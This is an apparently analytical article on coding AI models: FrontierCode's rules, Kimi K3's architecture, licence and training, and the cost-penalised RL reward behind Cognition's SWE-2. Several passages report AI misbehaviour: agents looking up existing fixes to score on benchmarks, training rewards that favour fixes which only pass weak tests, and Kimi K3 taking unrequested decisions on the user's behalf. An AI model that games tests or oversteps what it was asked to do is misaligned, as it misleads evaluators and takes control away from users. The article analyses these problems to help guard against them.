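In its post about Sonnet 5, Cognition warned that rankings might change slightly with "coming adjustments to FrontierCode". Eight days later, it reported SWE-1.7's results on version 1.1. The main change Epoch AI describes is that version 1.1 distinguishes legitimate internet use from consulting sources that contain the solution. A run that Cognition flags for unfair use scores zero. An agent working on the shop's bug could presumably read the manual for a date library, but not open the project's own later fix. Version 1.1 also reports results only for Main and Extended, not Diamond.

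The rule addresses a problem Cursor had measured on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents looked up existing fixes. Jain points out in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that benchmarks built from bugs that have already been fixed are especially exposed, because the answers are on the web or in the project's history. FrontierCode's tasks also come from public projects, but Cognition says that in 60% of the original tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. This gives some protection, because an agent that copies the merged change may still fail a blocker.

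Scores rose between the versions. Opus 4.8 went from 34.3% on Main in June to 46.5% in version 1.1. The new rule for unfair use doesn't explain the increase, because giving zero to some runs can't raise a model's score. Either version 1.1 allows some internet use that version 1.0 did not, or Cognition also changed the tasks, the criteria or the way it ran the models. In either case, a model's score on one version is a poor guide to how it would do on the other.

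### Cognition as examiner and candidate

Cognition decides what FrontierCode measures, approves every task, runs the tests, keeps the leaderboard and enters its own models. When SWE-1.7 came out, Tenobrus (2026) complained on X that Cognition's and Cursor's models each look good on their own maker's benchmark. The commenter in mekpro's Hacker News thread made the same complaint. The suspicion was also voiced in that thread that the training data and the test both come from users' sessions. This fits CursorBench better than FrontierCode, because CursorBench's tasks do come from real Cursor sessions, as Epoch AI notes.

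In Cognition's favour, outsiders wrote the criteria, and its own models don't lead the table. Its SWE-1.6 scored 9.4% on version 1.1, where Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (54.6%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (53.3%) lead and SWE-2 is behind both. Cognition later published FrontierCode 2.0, on which SWE-2 dropped far more than either rival. Using Devin to find exploits probably works against Cognition, if it has any effect, because the loopholes its own agent finds are then closed.

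This is good evidence against crude rigging, but SWE-2 could still have an advantage of a few points. Cognition's training and benchmark share engineering principles, which could give SWE-2 that advantage without any dishonesty. Three points would be enough to put it ahead of models it would otherwise trail.

Cognition's FrontierCode results have little independent confirmation. Epoch AI takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, and LLM Reference's public table, *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, lists Cognition as the evaluator, so their agreement with Cognition doesn't verify the numbers. Lu and colleagues invite other developers to have their models evaluated, but they keep the tasks private, so nobody can rerun the test without Cognition's help.

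*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a similar rubric-based test developed outside Cognition, gives FrontierCode some indirect support. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra take the top two places on both tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes sixth of seven on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and is about ten points behind the leaders on FrontierCode 1.1, although all three models are within a point of each other on DeepSWE. This support is limited to the ranking of other companies' models, where Cognition has less of a stake.

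Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, the leak of test material into training data. This makes it harder for other developers to train on them, but Cognition still has access to them all. The underlying projects are public, so any developer's model may have been trained on their code. For SWE-1.6, Baronio and colleagues checked that no repository supplied both training tasks and SWE-Bench Pro tasks. If Cognition published the same check for FrontierCode's repositories with each new SWE model, readers could see whether the model was trained on tasks from those repositories.

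## Kimi K3, the model SWE-2 starts from (July 2026)

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eight days after Cognition released SWE-1.7. At first, programmers could use it only through Moonshot's own apps and paid interface. Demand strained Moonshot's computing capacity within 48 hours, and the company stopped taking new subscribers, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. On 27 July, 45 days before SWE-2 came out, Moonshot published a technical report and the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download according to Willison (2026).

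Moonshot AI conceded in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the model scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The next open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. Kimi K3 also became the first open model to lead WebDev Arena, where developers choose between two models' versions of the same web page. It was 44 rating points ahead of Fable 5, which means developers would prefer Kimi K3's version about 56% of the time.

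The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* includes these coding results, with every model at its maximum effort:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 59.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 84.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 40.0% |

The lead on SWE-Marathon is the least reliable of these results because Fable 5 triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. On DeepSWE, Kimi K3 scored 67.3% in the public leaderboard's harness and almost the same in Moonshot's.

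Cognition had good reason to change its starting model. Before Cognition trained it, Kimi K3 already scored about 7 points higher than SWE-1.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 30 points higher on DeepSWE, although the two models may have been tested with different harnesses.

### Sixteen experts out of 896

Each token passes through 93 layers in Kimi K3. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes the token by itself. In 92 of the layers, the feed-forward part is a mixture of experts, a pool of 896 small networks. A router scores all 896 for each token and sends the token to the 16 with the highest scores. Two more experts process every token. The division of work among the experts develops during training, and nobody plans for one of them to handle Python, for example.

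A token therefore uses about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4%. This reduces the arithmetic, but all the parameters must still be held in memory because the next token may need any of the experts. Kimi K2 had 32.6 billion active parameters, according to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, so the new model needs roughly three times as much arithmetic per token. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, gives 49 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open model, so Kimi K3 needs a lot of arithmetic for an open model, though little for its size.

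Training a mixture of experts can go wrong if the router keeps choosing the same few experts. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so the rest stop improving. The chips holding the popular experts also become a bottleneck, because the other chips must wait for them. The router chooses 16 of 896 experts for each token, so an even split would give each expert one token in 56.

The usual remedy raises an underused expert's score and lowers an overused one's by a fixed amount. Small adjustments correct the imbalance slowly, and large ones overshoot. Moonshot instead uses each batch to calculate the adjustment that would give each expert its target share. It also wrote and published the code for a training library that copies busy experts onto other chips so that every chip processes exactly the same number of tokens.

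### A fixed-size memory for long tasks

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one. It keeps a record of each earlier token in memory, and both the memory and the work per token grow as the text gets longer. This is a problem for coding agents, which fill their context with files and test results. Kimi K3's context window holds about a million tokens.

Moonshot replaced 69 of the 93 attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains the method step by step. Each layer has 96 tables of 128 by 128 numbers. For each table, a token supplies a key (which works like an address), a value to store there, and a query (the address to read from). The model first fades the old contents, at a separate rate for each of the 128 rows. It then looks up what the table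 currently returns for the key and corrects it towards the new value:

new result = (1 − β) × old result + β × new value

The model sets β, between 0 and 1, for each token. Suppose the table returns 5 for a key and the new value is 9. If β is 0.75, the table will return 8 after the update. Without the correction, the table would add the new value to the old one and return a mixture. In a coding task, an agent that has just renamed a function needs the new name to replace the old one.

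A table of fixed size can't hold a million tokens exactly, and an agent may need the precise spelling of an error message it read 300 steps earlier. Moonshot therefore kept ordinary attention, in a compressed form, in the other 24 layers. By codepointer's calculation, those layers add 27 KiB of memory per token, whereas 93 such layers would add 105 KiB. Over a full context window, that comes to about 27 GiB instead of 105 GiB. The tables take up about 222 MiB regardless of text length, so the mixed design uses more memory than an all-attention design below roughly 2,900 tokens, though few coding tasks are that short.

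Attention Residuals, the other main change, affect how information moves from layer to layer. Each layer in a standard model adds its output to a running total, so each layer's contribution gets diluted as the total grows. Moonshot grouped Kimi K3's layers into eight blocks, and each layer can take more from some earlier blocks than from others. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, a model with this design matched a standard one while using 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Moonshot estimates that its changes to the design, data and training recipe together made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2.

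The saving benefits Moonshot, which paid for the first round of training, but Attention Residuals can cause a small problem for companies that retrain the model. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe how their company, Applied Compute, adapted its training service to the model. The software that generates rollouts multiplies two sets of Attention Residual weights when it loads the model, and reuses the result to save time. In RL the weights change with every update, so the stored result was soon out of date and silently corrupted the rollouts. Applied Compute fixed this by recalculating the result after each transfer of weights.

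### Four-bit weights and the machines to hold them

Moonshot stores the routed experts' weights in MXFP4, a format with four bits per number, and most of the rest in 16 bits. At 16 bits throughout, the model would take up about 5.6 terabytes instead of 1.56. Rounding a finished model this coarsely can damage it, so Moonshot simulated the rounding throughout post-training, a method called quantization-aware training.

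Feng and Bertoncini could fit the four-bit version on a single server of Nvidia B300 chips, and it ran well on two servers. A 16-bit version would need four servers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, connected by fast links, for serving the model to customers. One or two servers are enough to produce rollouts, but a service with many users at once runs more efficiently when the experts are spread over many chips.

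The compact format also helps with RL, where rounding in the generators can make their probabilities drift from the trainers'. With Kimi K3 and a 16-bit trainer, Feng and Bertoncini measured about the same mismatch whether the generator was four-bit or 16-bit. They suspect this is because only 47% of the parameters Kimi K3 uses for a token are in four bits, compared with about 97% in GLM-5.2.

Training still needs far more memory than running the model because the trainer keeps extra numbers for every parameter. One complete saved copy is about 28 terabytes, and writing it to shared storage would have taken 75 to 90 minutes before Feng and Bertoncini sped up the process. But a coding agent they trained from Kimi K3 reached within a day the performance that a model about a tenth of the size had needed several days to reach. This result covers one task and comes from a company that sells such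 training, but it fits the general point that RL works better from a strong start.

### What Moonshot charges

Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens and $15.00 per million output tokens. Input that its servers have recently processed and stored costs $0.30 per million. This discount matters a lot for agents because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, and only the end of it is new. Moonshot reports that more than 90% of input in coding work qualifies.

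Suppose an agent reads 2 million input tokens over a long task, counting repeats, and writes 40,000. If 90% of the input gets the discount, the task costs $0.54 for stored input, $0.60 for new input and $0.60 for output, or $1.74 in total. Without the discount, it would cost $6.60. Customers could also buy access from other companies. Superconductor (2026) found a dozen companies hosting the model in early August, with prices of $2.90 to $6.00 per million input tokens and output speeds of 22 to 133 tokens a second.

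Kimi K3 was already much cheaper to use than Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model. On the Artificial Analysis index it cost $0.95 per task against Fable 5's $2.75, or 65% less. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark it scored four points lower and cost 62% less, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Cognition reports a similar saving, 64%, for SWE-2 over Fable 5.1. The tests and the versions of Fable differ, but much of SWE-2's cost advantage probably comes from Kimi K3.

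### What the licence allows

The licence lets anyone use, modify and sell Kimi K3 and models derived from it, subject to two main conditions. The first applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business and, together with its affiliates, has more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using Kimi K3 or a derived model commercially.

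"Model as a Service" means giving others access to a model in a way that lets them meaningfully control its inputs, parameters or training data. It excludes end-user products in which the model works only inside particular features or harnesses. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. According to Exploring ChatGPT, Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements.

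Cognition's revenue is far above the threshold, but at launch it offered SWE-2 only inside Devin's products. The exception for harnesses, read literally, covers that use. The exception would be much harder to apply if Cognition sold other companies direct access to SWE-2 to build on. The requirement would then extend to Devin too, because it covers "any commercial purpose".

The second condition applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, which must prominently display "Kimi K3" in their user interface. Cognition's revenue in September was about $75 million a month, most of it presumably from Devin, so Devin appears to exceed the limit. Naming Kimi K3 in a blog post would not meet this condition. Moonshot exempts models that a company uses internally or through a hosting partner Moonshot has certified, and a private agreement could also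 change the terms. Kimi K2's licence already had the display rule, as Willison points out, but the requirement for a separate agreement is new.

### Nine specialists merged into one model

Moonshot began post-training by teaching the model to imitate a large set of examples. Many were records of agents at work, produced by earlier Kimi models and checked with human help. Moonshot then used RL to train nine specialists, one for each combination of three domains (general tasks, general agent work and coding agents) and three effort levels (low, high and max).

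Moonshot controlled effort with a token budget for each problem. According to Neurohive, any rollout that exceeds the budget gets a reward of −1. Moonshot started training with large budgets and gradually reduced them to get the more economical specialists. Suppose the leap-year bug has a budget of 40,000 tokens. A rollout that fixes it in 30,000 earns the normal reward, but once Moonshot halves the budget to 20,000, an identical rollout gets −1 even though the fix works. Using fewer tokens within the budget earns no extra reward, so a fix that takes 5,000 tokens earns the same as one that takes 19,000.

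Moonshot also guarded against reward hacking. The agent could get feedback from one verifier while it worked, but a hidden verifier tested the result on situations the agent had not seen. For instance, a fix that handled leap day only in 2024 would fail a hidden test for 29 February 2028. Moonshot created more than 51 million isolated test environments while training and evaluating the model.

Customers want one model, so Moonshot merged the nine specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A new model, the student, attempts a task. The specialist for that domain and effort level acts as the teacher and assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. The student's reward for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, kept within fixed limits. If the student gave a token 20% and the teacher gave it 40%, the reward is log 2, or about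 +0.69. If the teacher gave it 2%, the reward is about −2.3.

Without the limits, the student's average reward is highest when its probabilities match the teacher's. For example, if the teacher assigns two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% and the student assigns each 50%, the student's average reward is 0.5 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.5 × log(0.2/0.5), or about −0.22. If the student shifts to 80% and 20%, the average rises to zero, the maximum. The amount by which the average falls below zero is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence.

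The student gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary RL gives a single reward for the whole rollout. It also learns from its own mistakes. A student that only copied the teacher's finished attempts would get no practice at recovering from errors the teacher never makes. But the reward measures agreement with the teacher rather than success at the task, so this stage gives the student no direct incentive to find a better solution than the teacher would.

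The obvious alternative is to train one model on everything at once. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) calls this mixed RL, in which the system shuffles the tasks together and maximizes a weighted sum of their rewards. But the updates may compete, which *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives as a reason its developers also merged specialists. If the model instead trains on one domain after another, the result may depend on the order.

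The goals for different effort levels conflict especially directly, since the model should check one more file at max effort and stop at low effort. One training run can teach both behaviors if the model is told which level applies. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, contrasts DeepSeek V4, whose developers merged separate effort specialists, with Thinking Machines' Inkling, whose training stated the effort level in each task's instructions and penalized each token more heavily at low effort. Cognition also trained all of SWE-2's effort levels in a single run, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-2 Models by Cognition* (2026). Cognition had fewer conflicting goals to reconcile than Moonshot because it needed only a coding agent.

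### The limits Moonshot disclosed

Moonshot's announcement lists three weaknesses in Kimi K3. One is a general gap in user experience compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two are more specific and come from how Moonshot trained the model.

Kimi K3 was trained with all its earlier thinking in context. If a harness leaves some of it out, or a user switches to Kimi K3 halfway through a session with another model, its output quality may become "highly unstable". The model card gives an example in which a user asks for three random numbers, and the model thinks of five and reports three. If the user then asks for the other two, the model can answer only if the harness has sent its earlier thinking back. This dependence on earlier thinking is awkward for Devin, where the model can change mid-job, and for any job long enough that the harness has to shorten the history.

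The other weakness is what Moonshot calls "excessive proactiveness". Moonshot focused Kimi K3's training on long, difficult tasks, where an agent that keeps stopping to ask questions makes little progress. As a result, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it encounters a small problem or an unclear request. On FrontierCode, an unrequested change can reduce a correct solution's score to zero, as with the reformatted invoice code.

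Moonshot advises users to set explicit boundaries in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md, a file in the repository that contains instructions for agents. That works only for decisions a user thinks to rule out in advance. A company that retrains the model can instead penalize unwanted changes across thousands of tasks, if its verifiers detect them.

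## How SWE-2 was trained to weigh success against cost (September 2026)

If an RL reward depends only on success, a fix that costs $10 earns as much as one that costs $1. Nothing in such a reward discourages the model from reading one more file, which might help and rarely hurts. SWE-1.7 had picked up that habit on simple tasks. For SWE-2, Cognition subtracted the cost of each rollout from its reward:

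R = S − λₑ × C

S is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails. C is the rollout's cost, which Cognition wanted to keep as close as possible to what users pay. λₑ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of cost at effort level e, so medium, high and max each have their own. If C is in dollars and λ is 0.02, each dollar takes 0.02 off the reward, so a $5 rollout earns 0.90 if it succeeds and −0.10 if it fails. At that rate, a success is worth $50 of spending.

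Cognition says it derived this method from first principles. It made the penalty linear and tuned the λ for each effort level to the slope of the base model's cost–performance curve at that level, aiming to move the whole curve outward while keeping its shape. The derivations that follow are reconstructed from that description, so their algebra and numbers are not Cognition's.

### Why the penalty is a straight line

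RL raises the average reward over many rollouts. For the formula above, that average is

average R = success rate − λₑ × average C

The success rate and the average cost are also the axes of a cost–performance chart, so two versions of a model at the same point on the chart earn the same average reward, however their spending varies from task to task.

A quadratic cost penalty would train the model to spend evenly across tasks, but a good agent should spend little on a one-line correction and more on a difficult bug. Suppose the reward is R = S − 0.01 × C², where S measures success and C is the cost in dollars. Version A of a model spends $4 on every task, while version B spends $1 on half the tasks and $7 on the rest. Both solve 46% of the tasks, and a customer with 100 tasks pays $400 either way. But the average of C² is 16 for A and 25 for B, so A's average reward is 0.30 and B's is 0.21.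 With a linear penalty of 0.02 per dollar, both average 0.38.

Other curved penalties have the same fault. For A and B to tie, the penalties for $1 and $7 must add up to twice the penalty for $4. The same must hold for every other pair of costs and their midpoint, and only a straight-line penalty meets that condition. Moonshot's token budget for Kimi K3 is far from straight, since it applies no penalty up to the limit and then drops the reward to −1.

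A linear penalty suits money, because the tenth dollar on a bill is worth as much as the first, but it doesn't suit waiting time. For the bug detector SWE-Check, Feng and colleagues measured how long testers waited before switching to something else, and based the penalty for a given wait on the share of users who would have left by then. An extra second therefore added most to the penalty when users were leaving fastest.

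### How large each penalty should be

Suppose the base model solves a share f(c) of tasks when it spends c dollars on average. Its average reward is f(c) − λc, which changes by f′(c) − λ for each extra dollar, where f′(c) is the slope of the curve. If λ equals the slope at the point where an effort level starts, spending slightly more or less leaves the reward almost unchanged, because the changes in success rate and penalty cancel. If the curve flattens as cost rises, a larger move in either direction lowers the reward.

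The model therefore can't raise its reward by moving along its existing curve. It has to reach a point above that curve, where it succeeds more often at the same cost or equally often at a lower cost.

If λ were larger than the slope, training could raise the reward by making the model cheaper and worse. *AI-SearchPlanner* (2025) shows this effect in four versions of a model that plans web searches, trained with cost coefficients from 0.005 to 0.25. As the coefficient rose, the number of search turns fell until it converged on one, while the answers first got slightly better and then steadily worse. If λ were smaller than the slope, training could raise the reward by making the model spend more. If all three effort levels had the same λ, training would pull them towards the same balance of success and cost, leaving customers little to choose between.

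METR (2026) uses the same geometry, which is familiar from economics, to compare agents by their score minus the value of what they spend. Each agent's best level of spending is where its curve just touches a line of equal value, but drawing that line requires deciding how much a point of score is worth. Cognition instead started with the base model's curve and calculated the penalty, λ, that makes each effort level the best choice. The resulting λ depends on how much the base model gained from extra spending, and a customer may value a solved task quite differently. For example, a company losing thousands of dollars an hour to a bug would want a penalty much smaller than 0.02 per dollar.

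### A worked example

Suppose an invented base model solves 40% of tasks at $2 (medium), 46% at $4 (high) and 50% at $8 (max). Each extra dollar adds 3 percentage points between medium and high, and 1 point between high and max. The slope at high should lie between those figures, so 2 points per dollar is a reasonable estimate. If the curve keeps flattening, the slope must be more than 3 at medium and less than 1 at max. Using 4 and 0.5 as rough estimates, the penalties per dollar are 0.04 at medium, 0.02 at high and 0.005 at max.

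The table's middle columns show the average reward each level would earn at each of the three points. The last two columns show the reward for single rollouts.

| Effort level | λₑ | 40% at $2 | 46% at $4 | 50% at $8 | Failure costing $1 | Success costing $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| High | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| Max | 0.005 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.005 | 0.95 |

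Each level's reward is highest at its own starting point. At every level, a $10 success also scores well above a $1 failure, so the penalty doesn't make cheap failures attractive. The penalty matters for smaller decisions, such as whether to spend one more dollar. To be worthwhile, that dollar has to raise the chance of success by at least 4 percentage points at medium, 2 at high and 0.5 at max.

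Suppose running the online shop's full set of tests once more costs $0.50, and in one rollout out of 100 it reveals a mistake that the model then corrects. The extra run adds 0.01 to the average success rate. The penalty for its cost is 0.02 at medium, 0.01 at high and 0.0025 at max. Training would therefore discourage the extra run at medium, encourage it at max and do neither at high. Cognition observed this kind of difference in SWE-2, which does more complex checking at high and max.

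Now suppose training raises medium's success rate from 40% to 44% and lowers its cost from $2 to $1.50. The average reward rises from 0.32 to 0.38. The extra successes account for 0.04 of that increase, and the saving accounts for 0.02.

### One run for all three levels

Unlike Moonshot with Kimi K3, Cognition trained all the effort levels together, varying only the penalty between them. According to Raschka, developers typically put an effort label in the prompts during post-training to tell the model which level applies. When a user later chooses an effort level, that choice adds the same label to the prompt.

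The closest precedent is Thinking Machines' Inkling, which takes the requested effort as a number between 0 and 1 instead of a named level. Thinking Machines didn't publish the reward formula, but Raschka thinks it probably had the same form as Cognition's, a score for the answer minus a penalty that varies with effort. If so, Cognition's main changes were to add a rule for choosing the penalties and to base them on money instead of tokens. Nvidia first taught Nemotron 3 Ultra a medium-effort mode by training it to imitate another model's answers, then used that mode in about 2.5% of the RL prompts, with rewards adjusted for length.

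The levels are trained together and share the same parameters, so if the model learns to find the relevant file sooner at max, medium can benefit too. Training them together also avoids a merging stage. However, an update that helps one level may harm another.

The cost penalty also lets the model keep learning to be efficient from tasks it already solves every time. If rewards were only 0 and 1, eight successful rollouts on one task would all earn 1, and the model would learn nothing from them. With the penalty at high, a $2 success earns 0.96 and a $6 success earns 0.88, so training favours the cheaper one.

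If all eight rollouts fail, they all have negative rewards, and the cheapest has the best one, so training favours the rollout that gave up soonest. That saves money if the task is impossible, but it may also stop the model from finding a solution that takes longer. Moonshot dealt with this problem in an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with a method called Toggle, which Raschka describes. Training alternated between phases with and without a token budget, and the budget applied to a problem only once the model was solving it often enough. In a test on another Kimi model, Toggle cut the number of tokens by 25 to 30% with little change in benchmark scores. Cognition's formula does not require a minimum success rate before penalising cost, but removing tasks that the model always fails, as Cognition did for SWE-1.7, would prevent much of the harm.

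In Cognition's earlier SWE-Check project, Feng and colleagues found that a model trained from the start on both accuracy and speed tended to become very fast but miss real bugs. They got a better model by training for accuracy alone first, then adding a latency penalty in a much shorter second phase. During that phase, the model initially became faster with almost no loss of accuracy, but further gains in speed later led to noticeably more mistakes. A penalty was probably less risky for Kimi K3 because Moonshot had already trained it extensively with RL on coding tasks.

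Cognition's chart of the training run fits the theory. Park's *Cognition, Kimi K3 기반 코딩 모델 SWE-2 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, describes the points for medium, high and max all moving up and to the left during training. But the run also used new tasks and other changes to the recipe, so the chart can't show how much the choice of penalties contributed. Measuring that would take a second run with the same tasks and penalties chosen differently. Cognition says only that it believes the penalties helped make SWE-2 more efficient.

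### Dents, noise and slopes that go out of date

The slope argument assumes that the curve flattens steadily. Suppose instead that high solved only 42% of tasks at $4, with medium and max unchanged. That point would earn a higher reward than medium's only if λ were below 0.01 per dollar, and a higher reward than max's only if λ were above 0.02. No value satisfies both, so training would pull high towards medium or max.

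A customer with many tasks would lose little without a middle setting. Using medium for two-thirds of the tasks and max for the rest also costs $4 per task on average and solves 43.3% of them. But a customer with a single bug to fix can't mix settings this way, and may still want a middle one.

The slopes are also hard to measure, especially near the top of the curve, where extra spending raises the success rate only slightly. With 500 attempts at each level, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. If max scores 4 points more than high for an extra $4, the true slope could easily be between 0.25 and 1.75 points per dollar. More attempts would narrow that range, but they are expensive with a model of Kimi K3's size.

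A penalty set from the correct slope may stop fitting as training changes the curve. If training raises the success rate by 5 points at every cost, the slopes don't change and the penalties still fit. If training halves every cost, the curve gets steeper. High effort would then start from 46% at $2. With its old penalty of 0.02 per dollar, it would earn 0.42 there, the same at 50% for $4, and slightly more in between, so the model would be rewarded for spending part of the saving. If success rates get so high that more effort adds little, the old penalties become too large and high effort becomes more like medium.

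The SWE-Check project faced a similar problem. Feng and colleagues wanted to improve a score that combines precision (the share of reported bugs that are real) with recall (the share of real bugs that are reported). The score is calculated over the whole set of tasks, not by averaging scores for single rollouts, so they replaced it with a straight-line approximation around the model's starting values. This gave each rollout a reward of half its precision plus its recall. The slopes didn't change drastically during training, so they kept the weights fixed, but they suggested recalculating them if a model moved too far from its starting point. Recalculating the weights would also work for SWE-2's penalties.

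Another option is to fix a target instead of the cost penalty, λ. *ParetoSaddler* (2026), which is about improving harnesses rather than training models, includes a setting that minimizes cost while keeping quality at a required level. An RL version could give each effort level a target cost, raising λ when the model exceeds the target and lowering it when the model falls below it. The penalty would then follow the slope automatically. However, if the model became more efficient, it would keep spending up to its target unless someone lowered the target.

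The slope rule also does little to hold costs steady, because the average reward is nearly flat around each starting point. In the example, high still earns 0.34 at $8, compared with 0.38 at $4. In November, Cognition wrote that swings in rollout length had often destabilized its earlier training and that it had changed its algorithms for SWE-2.1 to reduce them. It did not attribute the swings to the cost penalty. Asynchronous training may also contribute, because the model's typical spending has already changed by the time the trainers process its rollouts.

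### What counts as cost

Relative prices affect the method, but a general rise in prices does not. If every price doubled, each rollout would cost twice as much, but the slope per dollar would halve, so λ × C would stay the same. At Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3, a rollout that reads a million stored tokens and writes 10,000 costs $0.45, while one that reads 200,000 stored tokens and writes 30,000 costs $0.51. Without the discount for stored input, the first would cost $3.15 and the second $1.05. Training would favour heavy reading with the discount and longer thinking without it, and the finished model would keep its habits if the prices changed.

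*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) separates the work an agent does from the price of that work, and uses cost per successful task as its final measure of efficiency. This measure is useful to a buyer, but it would make a poor reward for a model with several effort levels. In the worked example, a solved task costs $5 at medium, about $8.70 at high and $16 at max, so this reward would push all three levels towards cheaper behaviour.

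Money also leaves out some things that users care about. *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) describes a system that assembles a new team of agents for each request. Its reward subtracts separate penalties for tokens, delays, timeouts and additional tools and agents. These cover more than the bill does, but the developers have to choose each penalty's weight, whereas prices already determine the relative weight of tokens read and tokens written.

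A more serious problem is that the penalty applies to all work, including work whose value the verifier can't detect. A leap-year fix that works only for 2024 might pass a weak test and cost $0.50, while a proper fix with a new test might cost $2. With medium's penalty, the first scores 0.98 and the second 0.92, so training favors the first. Without the penalty, they would score the same. A cost penalty therefore requires stricter verifiers than a reward for success alone.

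Some researchers penalize only the part of an attempt that looks unnecessary. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) bases its penalty on the share of tokens that a model writes after it first reaches the correct answer. This is practical when a program can recognize the answer partway through the text, such as a number in a math problem. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent would be to penalize everything the model does after the tests first pass. That would cover useful work, such as checking whether the fix works in 2028, as well as waste, such as rereading the same file for the third time.

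## Reward baseline, rollout serving and training tasks (September 2026)

After applying the cost penalty to each rollout's reward, the training system subtracts a baseline to get the rollout's advantage. This baseline is usually the unweighted average reward for the same task, but Cognition has weighted the average by rollout length since SWE-1.6 and reports that this "significantly stabilizes training".

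### What the baseline is for

Each rollout contributes (R − b) × G to the update, where R is its reward, b is the baseline, and G is the gradient of the whole rollout's log-probability. Moving the parameters in the direction of G makes that rollout more probable. Without a baseline, the update would strongly push up the probability of both a success with a reward of 0.95 and a more wasteful one with a reward of 0.80, and it would depend heavily on which rollouts the model happened to produce.

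Subtracting b doesn't change the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to 1, so they can't all increase at once. G therefore averages to zero over all the rollouts the model could produce, and so does b × G. But a real batch contains only a few rollouts, so the update varies from batch to batch, and b affects how much. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver 2013, originally from 2001) showed that a baseline can reduce this variance without adding bias.

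The part of the variance that depends on b is

average of |G|² × (R − b)²

where |G|² is the squared size of the gradient. At the minimum, the slope with respect to b is zero:

average of |G|² × (R − b) = 0

Solving for b gives

b = (average of |G|² × R) / (average of |G|²)

The best baseline is thus an average reward that gives more weight to rollouts with large gradients. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that this baseline equals the plain average if reward is uncorrelated with |G|².

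Calculating |G|² separately for every rollout is impractical. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, replace it with the rollout's length. A rollout's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If those are about equally large and at right angles to one another, Pythagoras's theorem makes |G|² proportional to the number of tokens, L. The baseline becomes

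b = (sum of L × R) / (sum of L)

For a coding agent, L should count only the tokens the model wrote, because training doesn't adjust the probabilities of the files and test results the model read.

### Four rollouts of different lengths

In this example, two rollouts fix the shop's leap-year bug in 10,000 tokens each, and two fail after 20,000 and 40,000 tokens. Without the cost penalty, the plain baseline is 2/4, or 0.5, and the weighted baseline is 20,000/80,000, or 0.25.

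| Tokens | Reward | Advantage, plain | Advantage × tokens | Advantage, weighted | Advantage × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | +0.50 | +5,000 | +0.75 | +7,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | +0.50 | +5,000 | +0.75 | +7,500 |
| 20,000 | 0 | −0.50 | −10,000 | −0.25 | −5,000 |
| 40,000 | 0 | −0.50 | −20,000 | −0.25 | −10,000 |
| Sum | | 0 | −20,000 | +1.00 | 0 |

If every token counts equally in the update, the plain baseline pushes down the probability of much more text than it pushes up. Much of the probability it removes goes to text that the model didn't write in these four attempts, and the attempts give no evidence about that text. With the weighted baseline, the upward and downward pushes balance.

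The choice of baseline also has a large effect on variance here. If we use length for |G|² and leave out the division by four, the part of the variance that depends on b is 20,000 × (1 − b)² + 60,000 × b². It is 15,000 for the weighted baseline and 20,000 for the plain one, the same as with no baseline.

Long failures are common enough for this to matter. In AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, the documentation of a system for training web-browsing agents, failed rollouts average 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1. Dividing each rollout's contribution by its length, a common practice, makes the plain baseline balance. But according to the same document, each token of a long failure then gets less than half the weight of a token in a typical success, and the model drifts towards longer rollouts.

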